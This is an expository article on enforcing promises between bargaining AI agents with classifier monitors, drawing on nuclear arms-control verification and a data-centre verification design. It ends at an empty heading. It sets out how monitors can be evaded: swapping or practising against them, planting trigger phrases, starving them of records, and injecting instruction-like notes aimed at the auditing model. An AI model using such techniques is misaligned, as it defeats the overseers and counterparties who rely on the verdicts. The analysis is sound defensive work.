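# Monitoring Classifiers Supplied by the Other Side or Chosen Jointly to Enforce Promises Between Bargaining AI Agents

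## Why two bargaining AI agents would let a classifier judge their promises

AI agents are programs, most of them now running on large language models, that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Researchers expect them to act increasingly on behalf of people and organisations, and *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) lists contract negotiation and resource allocation among their tasks. Bargaining agents have to make promises about what they will do later. Some promises are easy to check, such as a payment by a certain date. Others concern what an agent does with information it receives, and no simple test can show whether the agent kept them. One remedy is a classifier, a model that learns from examples to sort inputs into categories. It would read the agent's records and judge whether the agent kept its promise. Both sides would then have to trust the classifier,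 even though one of them may have built it. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have deployed a classifier this way between bargaining AI agents. The available evidence comes from arms control, cryptography, experiments on language models and a few prototypes.

### The commitment problem

Suppose agent A buys pump housings for its company and agent B sells them for a manufacturer. If B shows A its cost figures, the two can work out a cheaper design and share the saving. But A also bargains with agent C, which sells for a competitor of B, and A could use B's figures to estimate the lowest price C would accept. So B asks A to promise not to use the figures when bargaining with B's competitors.

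Suppose the new design is worth 100 and A and B split it evenly. Using B's figures against C would bring A another 30 and cost B 70, because C would cut its price and win orders that B would have had. Once A has the figures, it gets 80 by breaking its promise and 50 by keeping it. B can work out beforehand that disclosing the figures would leave it with 50 − 70 = −20, so it doesn't disclose them. Both sides then get nothing, though both would have preferred the deal with the promise kept.

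This is a commitment problem. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight costly wars when a settlement that both prefer almost always exists. One of his two main answers was that states cannot commit to the settlement, because at least one side would have an incentive to renege. Fearon also thought that blaming the absence of a higher authority was not enough, and that one has to explain how the inability to make enforceable contracts blocks the particular bargain. For A and B, the obstacle is that A cannot return its knowledge of what B pays for aluminium, as it could return a faulty shipment.

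Fearon's other answer was private information together with an incentive to misrepresent it, and in this example solving that problem creates the commitment problem. Schelling (1980) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that an efficient division of gains requires each side to reveal its values with some truth, although each can also gain by deceiving. A would therefore have little reason to believe an unsupported statement from B about its costs. Audited books would be more credible, but they are also what A could best use against B.

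Being able to bind itself would be worth 50 to A. The general point goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which describes how a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom of choice. Its example for promises is a corporation's "right" to be sued. Without that right, the corporation could not borrow money or sign a contract with anyone it might harm, even though the right looks like a burden once a suit arrives.

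Courts or the prospect of future business could play this part for A and B, but both depend on B finding out about a breach, and B does not sit in on A's talks with C. As Schelling wrote, "Fulfillment is not always observable." Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot check how the voter voted, so he may have to pay according to who wins the election. A could likewise promise something that can be checked, such as paying C at least 45 euros per housing for six months, and invoices would show whether it complied. But that promise would also rule out lower prices that A negotiated honestly, and A could still use B's figures to press C on delivery times.

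An AI agent's promise is also not very reliable at present, even if nobody intends to cheat. In the synthetic workplace of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger models and models that reason before they answer dropped their promises when anyone told them directly that they could, whether or not that person had the authority to release them. Smaller models kept promises that the creditor had already waived. The setting was scripted and in English only, so the result may not carry over to commercial bargaining. If it does, C might talk A out of its promise with one sentence.

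### Why reading the other agent's code does not settle it

Since agents are software, B might hope to inspect A and see what it will do. Game theorists have studied this possibility since Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program to act for it, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One simple program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and if one submits anything else, the other's program defects. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria extremely fragile, because two slightly different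 versions of this program defect on each other.

Proofs allow more variation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that defects unless it finds a formal proof, below some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each seems to wait for the other. But the method needs an opponent that can be reasoned about formally, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about the output of a large neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds a general obstacle, Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has a given behavioural property. Proofs about particular programs are still possible,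 but a model with billions of learned weights is an unpromising candidate.

A program can run its opponent instead of proving things about it. In one design, the program cooperates with a small probability ε; otherwise it simulates the opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the ε chance ends the chain after about 1/ε programs on average. Cooper and colleagues point out that this works even against programs that nobody can interpret. The obstacle for A and B is that B would need a runnable copy of A with all its instructions and private data, including the most A is willing to pay B. B would also have to run that copy on A's conversation with C, which has not happened yet.

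In practice, agents see only parts of one another. For instance, a company may let outsiders query its model without showing them the weights. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to such partial transparency, and in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. (They regard this as a warning because they are concerned about agents colluding against human overseers.) A monitor also makes A partly transparent, since B learns one fact about A's conduct without being able to read A itself.

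### What a classifier could catch that a filter would miss

The simplest monitor is a keyword filter, but A can leak or use B's information without triggering it. Suppose B has told A that its unit cost is 41.20 euros, including 17.60 for aluminium, and the filter searches A's messages to C for those two numbers and B's name. A could tell C that a comparable maker produces the part for a little over forty-one. If C's own aluminium bill is 20.50, A could tell C that it pays about a sixth too much for metal. A could also mention none of this and open at 43, when a week before the disclosure it would have opened at 52.

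A wider filter that flags every offer between 41 and 45 would catch the last case, but it would also flag A for working out 43 from public prices after aluminium became cheaper. The offer is the same in both cases, so any evidence of where the number came from lies in A's records: its notes, its drafts, and the files it opened before making the offer. A classifier trained on many transcripts, labelled by whether they contain forbidden use, could weigh these signs together. This gives up exactness in order to judge what exact methods cannot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* makes a similar trade by having language models interpret the meaning of an opponent's code instead of using formal proof.

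How well a classifier would do this has to be tested. If A's records leave out the step where A used B's figures, the classifier can judge only from the pattern of offers. The filter still has one advantage, since both sides can read every line of it.

A, the side whose agent made the promise, is the bound party. B, the side that received it, is the relying party. If B promises something in return, such as to keep A's order forecasts confidential, each side is both a bound party and a relying party. The monitor is the classifier that reads the bound party's records or actions and judges whether the promise was kept. The verdict is the output the monitor releases, usually a single bit indicating compliance or breach.

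The monitor's detection rate is the share of real breaches that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that it flags as breaches. A case is one complete bargain between A and C. In the example, the detection rate is 0.9 and the false alarm rate is 0.05. These figures are assumptions, not experimental results.

B can't tell from these two rates alone how far to believe a particular verdict of breach, because an accusation is less reliable the more often A keeps its promises. Suppose A breaks its promise in 100 of 1,000 bargains. The monitor flags 90 of those, and it also flags 45 of the 900 in which A kept its promise, so one accusation in three is false. If A breaks its promise in only 10 of 1,000 bargains, the monitor flags 9 of those and about 50 of the 990 in which A kept its promise, so most accusations are false.

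### Blocking a breach or reporting it

A monitor can act before or after a breach. A blocking monitor stands between A and C and holds back any message that would break the promise. This would take a choice out of A's hands, as in Schelling's examples of bank vaults with time locks and trucks with signs announcing that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a layer between agents that checks and repairs their messages, though its aim is to recover gains that clumsy bargaining loses. *Treaty-Following AI* puts the block inside the agent. It proposes that states deploy agents that follow instructions except where these would breach a designated treaty, partly because the alternative, intrusive monitoring of compliance, risks exposing sensitive information.

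A reporting monitor checks the records after the bargain is over and reports to B whether A complied. By then the harm is done, so the report deters A only if a reported breach leads to a penalty, such as a forfeited deposit or the end of the relationship. The advantage of checking afterwards is that the monitor can examine the whole bargain, which matters when a breach is detectable only from the sequence of offers.

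Blocking and reporting monitors also differ in how often they raise false alarms and how much harm those alarms do. Suppose a blocking monitor wrongly stops 5 percent of honest messages, each independently of the others. A bargain of 20 honest messages then gets through without interruption only 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36 percent. A reporting monitor with the same rate judges the bargain once and wrongly accuses A in 5 percent of honest cases. But A may only have to reword a blocked message, while a false report can cost it the deposit. A and B are considering a reporting monitor.

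### Who made the monitor

With the monitor in place, B has to trust the monitor instead of A, so A's promise is only as credible as the monitor. Adding a second classifier to check the first would raise the same doubt about the second. Existing research on agents' promises has a small-scale version of this problem. The benchmark in *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests whether agents promise things they cannot deliver, using a checker that looks for a tool call that would make the promised act possible. The checker's precision limits how far one can trust the absolute rates of empty promises it finds. Its errors were presumably unintentional, since nobody stood to gain from them.

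Either A or B could gain from supplying the monitor, where the supplier is the party that trained it or last had sole control of it. If A is the supplier, every breach that the monitor overlooks is worth 30 to A. If B is the supplier, B might collect A's deposit on a false accusation, and B's software would read records containing A's budget and A's terms with C. An outside supplier helps only while neither side can pay it off. Schelling made this point about a house buyer who binds himself to a low price by betting with a third party that he will not pay more. The seller can pay the third party to call off the bet.

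Rivals have nonetheless accepted such exposure before. Schelling writes in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that enemies in ancient times exchanged spies to help authentic information get across. A classifier is in some ways harder to accept than a spy, because its behaviour depends on learned weights that neither side can easily read. A supplier can plant a hidden trigger, an input pattern that makes the classifier return whatever verdict the supplier wants. Even one-bit verdicts can leak the bound party's secrets to the relying party. And if each side brings its own classifier, the two may disagree about the same records.

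## How arms control decides who supplies the measuring instrument

Nuclear arms control has faced the supplier problem for decades, with radiation detectors instead of classifiers. One state makes a declaration about its weapons, such as that an object on a missile is not a warhead, and inspectors from another state check it with an instrument. The inspected state, called the host, is the bound party, and the inspecting state is the relying party. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) identify the main difficulty as the requirement that inspectors verify the declaration without observing any sensitive information. Without that requirement, standard detectors would be enough, as they already are for nuclear waste and spent fuel.

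### Certification and authentication

An instrument has to pass two tests, one for each side. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019) defines the host's test, certification, as the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use in its facilities and will not reveal sensitive information outside the agreement. The inspectors' test is authentication, by which they gain confidence that the equipment gives correct and complete data. (In computer security, the same word means checking who a user is.) Brotz reduces both tests to one requirement, that the equipment do what the two sides agreed and nothing more. This rules out a hidden transmitter, which could expose the host's secrets, and a routine that adds counts to a weak reading, which would mislead the inspectors.

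According to MacArthur and colleagues, the host requires total confidence in certification, while the inspecting side requires only "appropriate" confidence in authentication. They give two reasons why this imbalance is smaller than it appears. First, most treaties are reciprocal, so a host that exploits its position can expect the same treatment when its own inspectors visit the other side. Second, either side can veto the design. The first reason would matter little between agents A and B unless B had also made a promise that A wanted monitored.

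Passing both tests once is not enough, because someone may alter the instrument afterwards. Suppose the inspectors examine a detector on Monday and the host's engineers examine it alone on Tuesday. The engineers can check that it contains no transmitter, but they can also change its software, which would invalidate Monday's examination. If the host goes first, the inspectors could add a memory chip afterwards. Each side therefore wants to be the last to examine the detector in private, but they cannot both be last, as MacArthur and colleagues pointed out in their talk slides. The inspectors cannot easily solve this by taking the detector home after the visit, because by then it has measured a secret object. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, ruled out selecting devices for outside laboratory tests after such a measurement.

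### Host-supplied and inspector-supplied equipment

Brotz likewise treats whoever last had sole control of the equipment as its supplier. If the host buys a commercial detector and has it ready when the inspectors arrive, the detector counts as host-supplied, even though the manufacturer has no stake in the treaty. Tolk recommended buying hardware and software, including compilers, anonymously so that an adversary could not alter them before delivery. This protects the buyer, but the other side still has only the buyer's word that nobody changed the detector after it arrived.

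The side that does not supply the equipment has the harder job of checking it. A host that supplies the detector already knows what is inside, while the inspectors must look for tampering by someone who would gain from it. MacArthur and colleagues give the Los Alamos prototype FMTTD as an example, and note that inspectors often get only a very constrained chance to authenticate a system the host has designed and built. In most International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards inspections, the agency instead designs, builds and authenticates the equipment, and the host then gets a chance to certify it.

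Inspector-supplied equipment has a further weakness, because the host can use its examination of the equipment as cover for tampering. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, call certification a prime opportunity for tampering, since the host may get intrusive access to the device, perhaps with no inspector present. By Brotz's definition, a detector built by the inspectors becomes host-supplied if the host's engineers have unsupervised access to it overnight.

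### What New START required

Under New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, the inspecting state supplied the radiation detectors unless both states agreed in the treaty's commission that the host could supply them. The host used the detectors to show that an object it had declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear, while the inspectors chose the measuring point and watched.

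The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out what happened to inspector-supplied detectors. Before the first use, the inspecting state gave the host one specimen of each model to buy or examine. The host then had 30 days to say whether it would permit the model, and the inspecting state could not bring any to an entry point on the host's territory until it had permission. (Vavrek and colleagues describe the rule as sending copies 30 days before an inspection. In the treaty text, the 30 days run from the host's receipt of the specimen.)

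Once it had permission, the inspecting state brought one to three sets of detectors to each point of entry, and the host had eight hours to examine them. The host's engineers could partly disassemble the detectors and use any method that did no damage, but the inspecting state's representatives had to be present. Under the earlier START treaty, the rules of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission had allowed five days. The sets then stayed in a secure room on the host's territory, in tamper-proof containers supplied by the inspecting state, and nobody could access them unless representatives of both states were present. When an inspection team arrived, it checked the containers, chose a set and had up to four hours to confirm that it worked. If all the containers showed signs of tampering, the team could use another set it had brought, once the host had examined it.

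The specimen partly solves the problem of the last look. The host could study the specimen privately for weeks, but was never supposed to have sole control of the sets meant for inspections. When the host supplied the detectors, the inspecting state received the specimen, along with documents on the physical principles and design, and put its own seals on the stored sets. Both arrangements depended heavily on containers and seals inside the host's territory. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host with a state's resources could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace.

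These precautions were probably adequate for what the detectors did. The host's escorts took two readings of the background radiation, averaged them, and added four times the square root of the average. An object counted as non-nuclear if its reading was no higher than the result. With an average background of 100 counts, the limit was 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. Random variation around 100 counts is typically about 10, so a harmless object would rarely exceed the limit. The figures went into the inspection report, where both sides could see them. Authentication was correspondingly light. The main check on an inspector-supplied detector was whether its sensitivity to a known neutron source came within 15 percent of the laboratory value, and Vavrek and colleagues found little or no testing for tampering with the counter's software. Software that gave correct readings during calibration and false ones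 afterwards would have passed.

The rules no longer bind anyone, because New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) reported that the United States had not responded to a Russian offer to keep to the central limits informally. The offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The equipment rules had gone unused since 2020, when the pandemic halted on-site inspections, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. A month earlier, Washington had declared Russia non-compliant for refusing to facilitate inspections, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). Rules about detectors could not help once one side refused to admit inspectors.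 Donald Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but Outlook India reports that Beijing considers it too early to take part.

### Reducing a secret measurement to one bit

Measuring an actual warhead is harder, because the raw reading is secret. The usual solution is an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that lets a device examine secret data but release only an agreed, non-sensitive result. MacArthur and colleagues describe several layers of protection around the warhead and the electronics, so that no single failure exposes the secret. But a barrier that let no information through would be useless to the inspectors, because they would have no way to confirm the declaration.

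The attribute method reveals a little information. The two sides agree on a property and a threshold, and the device shows the inspectors only whether its secret reading is above or below that threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, they agree that an object must contain at least 2 kilograms of plutonium to count as a warhead. If the device measures 3.4 kilograms, a green light comes on. The same light would come on at 2.1 or 6 kilograms, so the inspectors learn little about the design. Vavrek and colleagues put the typical output of an information barrier at one to six bits. A monitor with a one-bit verdict would be a device of this kind.

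Under New START, an inspector could notice that a neutron count looked odd, but a green light looks the same whether the device works or someone has wired it to stay green. The more the barrier hides, the more the inspectors have to rely on knowing the device itself. The host also has to worry that the device could reveal information in ways other than the light. Tolk gives the example of counting time, since a short time would indicate a stronger source.

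*Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015) discusses a method, proposed by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, that avoids having a digital computer process the secret. The host preloads simple analogue detectors with the inverse of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. When the detectors measure a genuine warhead, the two images add up to a featureless one, which reveals nothing about the design. But the host could also load a detector to match a fake. Marleau therefore has the host present several loaded detectors and several items, and the inspectors choose which detector measures which item. A detector prepared for a fake may then be paired with a genuine warhead and expose the cheating. This works only statistically, over many pairings, and the inspectors still need at least one object they already know is genuine.

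### The Los Alamos procedure of 2012

MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory also relied on the inspectors' choice, but applied it to whole instruments. They proposed a six-step procedure that would satisfy both sides without giving either sole control at the end.

The first step is joint development, in which the two sides design the instrument together, share as much of the building and testing as they can, and each keep an identical reference copy. Both then know what the instrument can do and what it should look like inside. Brotz's work suggests that being involved from the start helps because each stage of development can be compared with the one before, such as a circuit diagram with the requirements, and then the board layout with the diagram. These functional comparisons check whether two different things do the same job. They leave some room for doubt, and many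 of the tools for them do not exist yet. If one side delivers a finished device, the other has to compare it directly with the requirements, which is harder and less certain. Once both sides trust a version, though, they can check later copies of its software against it bit for bit.

In the second step, the host certifies several copies of the instrument, so it knows that whichever copy the inspectors choose will keep the host's secrets. The inspectors gain no confidence from this step and may even lose some, because the host has had the copies to itself.

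They make up for it in the third and fourth steps. The inspectors pick one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home, and the remaining copies are stored under joint seal as spares. In their own laboratory, the inspectors can run any test they like on the copy they took. The simplest test, which could be very useful, is to check whether it exactly matches the documented design. They never open the copy that will do the measuring, which the host was the last to examine privately, so the host's certification of it still stands. As long as the copies are identical, whatever the inspectors find in their copy is also true of the one used for the inspection.

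The protection random selection gives depends on how many copies the host certifies and how many the inspectors take home to examine. Suppose the host certifies ten copies, and the inspectors use one and take one home, where they are sure to find any tampering. The host's best choice is to tamper with five. The chance that the inspectors use a tampered copy and take home a clean one is then 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 percent, and they catch the tampering half the time. If they take three copies home, the host does best by tampering with only two. It then succeeds about 13 percent of the time, and the inspectors catch it in just over half of cases. Those odds might well deter a host that stood to lose the whole treaty. But random selection doesn't protect against a flaw in the shared design, because all ten copies would have it. Only careful examination during joint development or in the laboratory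 would reveal such a flaw.

Random selection also requires the host to guard the instrument from certification until the inspection, and the inspectors to guard both chosen copies from the moment they choose them. If someone alters either copy after that, the laboratory results from one no longer apply to the other.

In the fifth step, the two sides test the selected instrument together at the host's site, usually shortly before the inspection. The test is meant to show the inspectors that the instrument works, but it is difficult to do well. The natural test would be to measure an object without giving the instrument any information about its contents. For these instruments, such an object would contain several kilograms of weapons material, and the host would almost certainly know which object it was. MacArthur and colleagues suggest that a pulse generator could imitate the signals instead,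 which would test everything except the detectors. Tolk warned more generally that performance tests will not reveal a "hidden switch", a feature that makes the equipment work correctly in tests and give altered results in use.

The sixth step is the inspection itself, with an instrument that the host has certified and whose twin the inspectors have taken apart.

MacArthur and colleagues add a rule that neither side may put a "black box" into the design, meaning any mechanical, electrical or procedural element that the other side does not fully understand. Their slides also exclude secret keys. The sides share access points for examining the equipment, but each may keep its testing methods private. The documentation must be detailed enough for an outsider to build the instrument. The ban on black boxes protects the host from hidden recorders and the inspectors from hidden switches, and it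 favours the simplest possible instruments. A trained classifier would fit the rule badly because its weights are opaque.

When the procedure was proposed, it was uncertain how well it would work in practice. The proposal assumed that both sides were committed to the agreement. That is a strong assumption for a procedure meant to detect cheating, although a state can want a treaty to survive and still be tempted to cheat on it. The AVNG project, which built a Russian measuring system, had explored some of the issues in joint development but was not a true example of it. The proposal described random selection as potentially cumbersome and expensive, with poorly understood practicalities. It also noted the lack of any known comprehensive study of what testing a host would allow on its site. Twelve years later, after several field exercises, Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication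 an open problem.

### Testing for tampering with random inputs

Vavrek and colleagues studied the case where the inspectors supply an instrument and the host has had it for certification. A common check is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software and compare it with the original's. But the host could leave the main program untouched and change something it depends on, such as a library or the setting that determines which library it loads. They therefore tested the behaviour of the whole system, using differential fuzz testing.

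Before handing the instrument over, the inspectors run it through a long, secret series of random settings and record the output. When they get it back, they repeat the series and compare the results. Radioactive decay is random, so even an untouched instrument never gives exactly the same measurements twice. The comparison therefore has to allow for noise, unlike a test of an ordinary program, where any difference would point to tampering. For each of 1,024 energy channels, Vavrek and colleagues squared the difference between the two counts and divided it by their sum, then averaged the results over all the channels. A channel that recorded 100 counts the first time and 120 the second would score 20²/220, or about 1.8. Noise alone should give an average of around 1, and much higher values suggest that something has changed.

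They tried this on a gamma-ray detector with a small caesium source and wrote two attacks for it. In the first, the host has removed a tenth of the material from a weapon and knows that the inspection will take place between two and three in the afternoon. During that hour, the altered software duplicates 10 percent of the detector's counts at random. The inspectors varied the system clock, among other settings, between one and four o'clock, so about a third of their measurements fell in the window. The untampered system never crossed the alarm threshold of 2 in 100 comparisons, while the tampered system crossed it 38 times.

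In the second attack, the software compared the total count with the total it expected, without using a clock, and added or removed counts to bring the two closer together. Random changes to the detector's settings also change the total, so the software kept correcting measurements that needed no correction, and 70 of 100 comparisons crossed the threshold. This time Vavrek and colleagues had set the threshold at 4, probably because the detector's response had drifted between the two series. One comparison on the untampered system still crossed it, and their rule was to raise an alarm if any comparison did, so they would have accused an honest host. The gap between 1 and 70 is wide enough that a better rule could separate the two cases. But Vavrek and colleagues admit that they adjusted the thresholds somewhat ad hoc, and they ran both series in the same place within a few hours. A detector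 taken abroad and back would have had much more opportunity to drift.

The method would be even harder to use with real warheads. The host must give up control of the instrument before the test. In the basic version, the test also comes after the inspection, when a host may be unwilling to part with a device that has measured a secret object. Testing before the inspection avoids this problem and also guards against software that deletes itself once it has done its work. An information barrier releases only a few bits, which leaves little to compare, and designers often give warhead-measuring devices few adjustable settings as a security precaution.

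Random settings could also trigger both attacks. A more careful attacker could program the software to start the attack only when the energy spectrum showed weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. Tests with caesium would then never trigger the attack, however many settings the inspectors tried. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that inspectors may need to test with standard uranium and plutonium sources instead, although these are harder to work with.

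## Monitors supplied by one side, or one by each side

A and B have to decide where their monitor runs as well as who supplies it. Running it on B's computers would give B access to all of A's records, so A would insist on running it on its own premises or in some sealed place. Either location gives A an advantage, whoever supplies the monitor, because A writes the records and can choose which ones to submit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with using AI systems to watch a state's personnel, which is that it is easy to give a monitor information but hard to prove that the information is complete.

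### If B supplies the monitor

B wants the monitor to catch breaches, so only A has a reason to stop it from doing so. A could replace the copy on its machines with one that always returns "compliant". It could also test its notes on the unmodified copy, rewording them until the copy returns "compliant" and saving only the last version. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend hiding a classifier's workings and its verdicts from the monitored country to make this kind of evasion harder.

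But A needs to examine the monitor to protect itself from B. B could train it to report a breach whenever a record contains a certain phrase, such as "subject to the usual tolerance on flange depth". A's records include the messages B sent, so B could put the phrase in its cost disclosure and later collect A's deposit without access to A's systems. B could also train the monitor to report a breach whenever A's notes show a budget above 50 euros per housing, which would leak information about A's budget.

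If B lets A have the monitor, A can run it on past bargains it knows were honest and count the false alarms. This would show whether the monitor is too harsh in general, but it would probably not reveal the phrase about flange depth, since no past record is likely to contain it.

### If A supplies the monitor

A could plant a trigger phrase in the monitor and write that phrase into its notes whenever it meant to break the promise. Or A could train the monitor only on crude breaches, such as copying 41.20 into a message to C, so that the monitor would miss an opening offer that A had based on B's figures. B would find it hard to tell this sabotage from incompetence, and A could plausibly claim incompetence.

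B has much less opportunity to cheat here. It could search for wording that makes the monitor flag an honest record and put that wording into its messages, but it would have to find a weakness that A had left by accident. A has no reason to make its own monitor leak, but A still has to be careful about the weights. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so if A trained the monitor on real transcripts, B might be able to recover some of them.

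B can test the monitor on invented bargains with planted breaches, but not on A's real records. A could offer its own test results instead. Scher and Thiergart considered a similar case, in which developers report evaluations of their own models, and concluded that such reports alone provide very little confidence.

### If each side brings its own

Each side could supply a monitor to read the same records on A's premises. Each would then have a verdict from a monitor it trusts, but somebody still has to decide what happens when only one monitor reports a breach. If A forfeits its deposit only when both monitors report a breach, A can supply one that never does. If one report is enough, B can supply a monitor that reports breaches too readily. B's monitor can also still leak A's records. The benefit of using two monitors is that neither side can secretly fix both verdicts, and both sides can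 treat a disagreement as a sign that the case needs a closer look.

| Supplier | Who could make it blind | Who could make it accuse falsely | Who could make it leak | What the other side can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (relying party) | A, by swapping the copy, practising on it or withholding records | B, with a phrase in its own messages to A | B, by tying the verdict to A's budget | A can study the weights and test past bargains, unless B hides the monitor |
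| A (bound party) | A, with a phrase in its notes, poor training or missing records | B, if it finds an accidental weakness | Nobody has a motive, but the weights may reveal A's transcripts | B can test invented bargains, but not A's real records |
| Each its own | A, by withholding records, or through its own monitor if both must report a breach | B, through its own monitor if one report is enough | B, through its own monitor | Each can test the other's monitor within the limits above |

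### What carries over from measuring instruments

Swapping a classifier is easier to guard against than swapping a radiation detector, because a classifier is a file, and changing a single weight changes its hash. If A and B each keep the hash of the monitor they agreed on, B can check within seconds whether the file on A's machine has changed. The hash doesn't show that A ran that file, ran it on the right records or reported the true result. Some processors can help with this because they have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that hides data even from the computer's owner, and can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running there.

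Testing is also easier, because it needs no plutonium and A and B can run the monitor on as many imaginary bargains as they like. But they cannot test every possible input. If the trigger is five particular words in a row from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about three million years.

The Los Alamos procedure relied on random selection, which adds little for a classifier because all copies of a monitor should be identical files. If A had tampered with one copy, B could detect the change by checking its hash, without taking any copies away to inspect. If A had trained a trigger into the monitor before copying it, every copy would contain the trigger, and inspecting one in B's laboratory would reveal it only if B knew how to find it.

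Finding it is harder than finding a hidden transmitter in a detector. An engineer who opens the detector can usually tell what each part is for, and can ask about any part that isn't in the circuit diagram. Because the monitor's weights have no such diagram, B can read every one of them and still not know which, if any, make the monitor respond to a phrase about flanges.

### The Glass Perimeter

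Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a design for data centres that is intended to work without either side trusting the other's equipment. It is meant for treaties between rival states about what they may do with AI. The design is also called Glass Perimeter, because the two sides' computers connect only through optical fibre.

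Cankaya assumes that neither state will ever trust the other's chips, however closely it inspects them. Researchers have built sabotaged chips by altering only the trace chemicals in the silicon, which leaves no extra circuit to find. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In the Glass Perimeter, each side therefore uses its own computers, and the two sides need to inspect only the optical parts between them. The most important of these parts is a splitter, where two glass fibres join so that the same light reaches both sides.

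Suppose A's agent runs in a data centre of this kind and offers C 43 euros per housing. A device that B trusts sits on the cable leaving the servers. It hashes everything that passes, without identifying where messages begin or end, and sends only the hashes to B. A receives a copy of the hashes through a splitter and recomputes them from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the device sent nothing else. A keeps the traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which messages.

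Weeks later, B picks some of these hashes for an audit. The request enters a sealed room in A's building through a one-way link, and A has to supply the traffic that matches it. An edited version of the offer would have a different hash, and if A supplies nothing, it fails the audit. The room holds an auditor computer from each side and a neutral third machine, which all receive the same data. They check the hashes and then rerun A's model on the original input to see whether it makes the same offer. The rerun should also reproduce any notes the model wrote before making the offer, even if A never submitted them.

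Repeating a model's output exactly is hard because computers round their results at each step, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. That order varies with the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles at once. Cankaya proposes that A log these details, of which only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. He has demonstrated an exact simulation of this kind for a language model with about four billion weights.

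B may not trust any chip that is fast enough for this work. In that case, B's small trusted computer can send the job to a fast processor but withhold the output A claimed, so the processor cannot simply copy it.

The computers then judge whether the offer broke the promise, and nothing leaves the room unless their verdicts agree. The verdict goes out through a device that A controls, so A can read it before B does. The device retransmits the light signal, changing its timing if necessary, to remove anything B's computer might have hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter returns a copy to B's computer, so A cannot alter the verdict without B noticing.

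The design stops A from altering its records afterwards, which was a problem under all three supply arrangements. It also makes practising against the monitor riskier, because B can audit old traffic with software built after A made the offer, which A could not have tested its notes against. B cannot release an accusation on its own, but it can still leak information by deliberately making its computer return a wrong verdict, because the missing result is a signal. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and would have the two sides agree beforehand on how many faults to tolerate.

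The weakest part is the judging. Comparing verdicts shows whether the computers ran a classifier faithfully, but it doesn't show much about whether the classifier is any good. If A's and B's computers run the same classifier, a trigger hidden in it will produce the same wrong verdict on both. Cankaya's rules suggest using separate classifiers, since he treats software as untrusted unless the side relying on it made it or can formally verify it. But separate classifiers will sometimes disagree about honest conduct. If each has a false alarm rate of 5 percent and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent, of honest cases. With 300 audits a day, that would mean about 28 investigations a day in which A had done nothing wrong. The draft leaves open what an investigation would involve.

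Cankaya lists as an open question whether the classifiers can resist deliberate deception. A could write text into its records that reads as an instruction to the auditing model, such as a note that legal counsel has already cleared this bargain. He also asks whether random checks could deter anyone from planting a trigger when methods for finding one are immature. The nearest prototype he cites for the judging step is Hausenloy and Li's, in which a language model used data on power use, memory and temperature to judge whether chips were training a model or running one. That is a much simpler question than whether A used B's figures.

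Much of the hardware is also unproven. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a schematic design for the device that records the hashes, but does not address whether the recorded work complies with any rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists such devices among the open engineering problems and warns that many verification technologies still have to be built or stress-tested. Cankaya also asks how to install the equipment securely and supply it with power.

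The arrangement would also be too expensive for A and B. Cankaya thinks the sealed room could be as small as three server racks, but it needs guards and sensors, and a deal over pump housings would hardly pay for them. The arrangement might make sense if thousands of bargaining agents shared one data centre.

### Classifiers run by the monitored side

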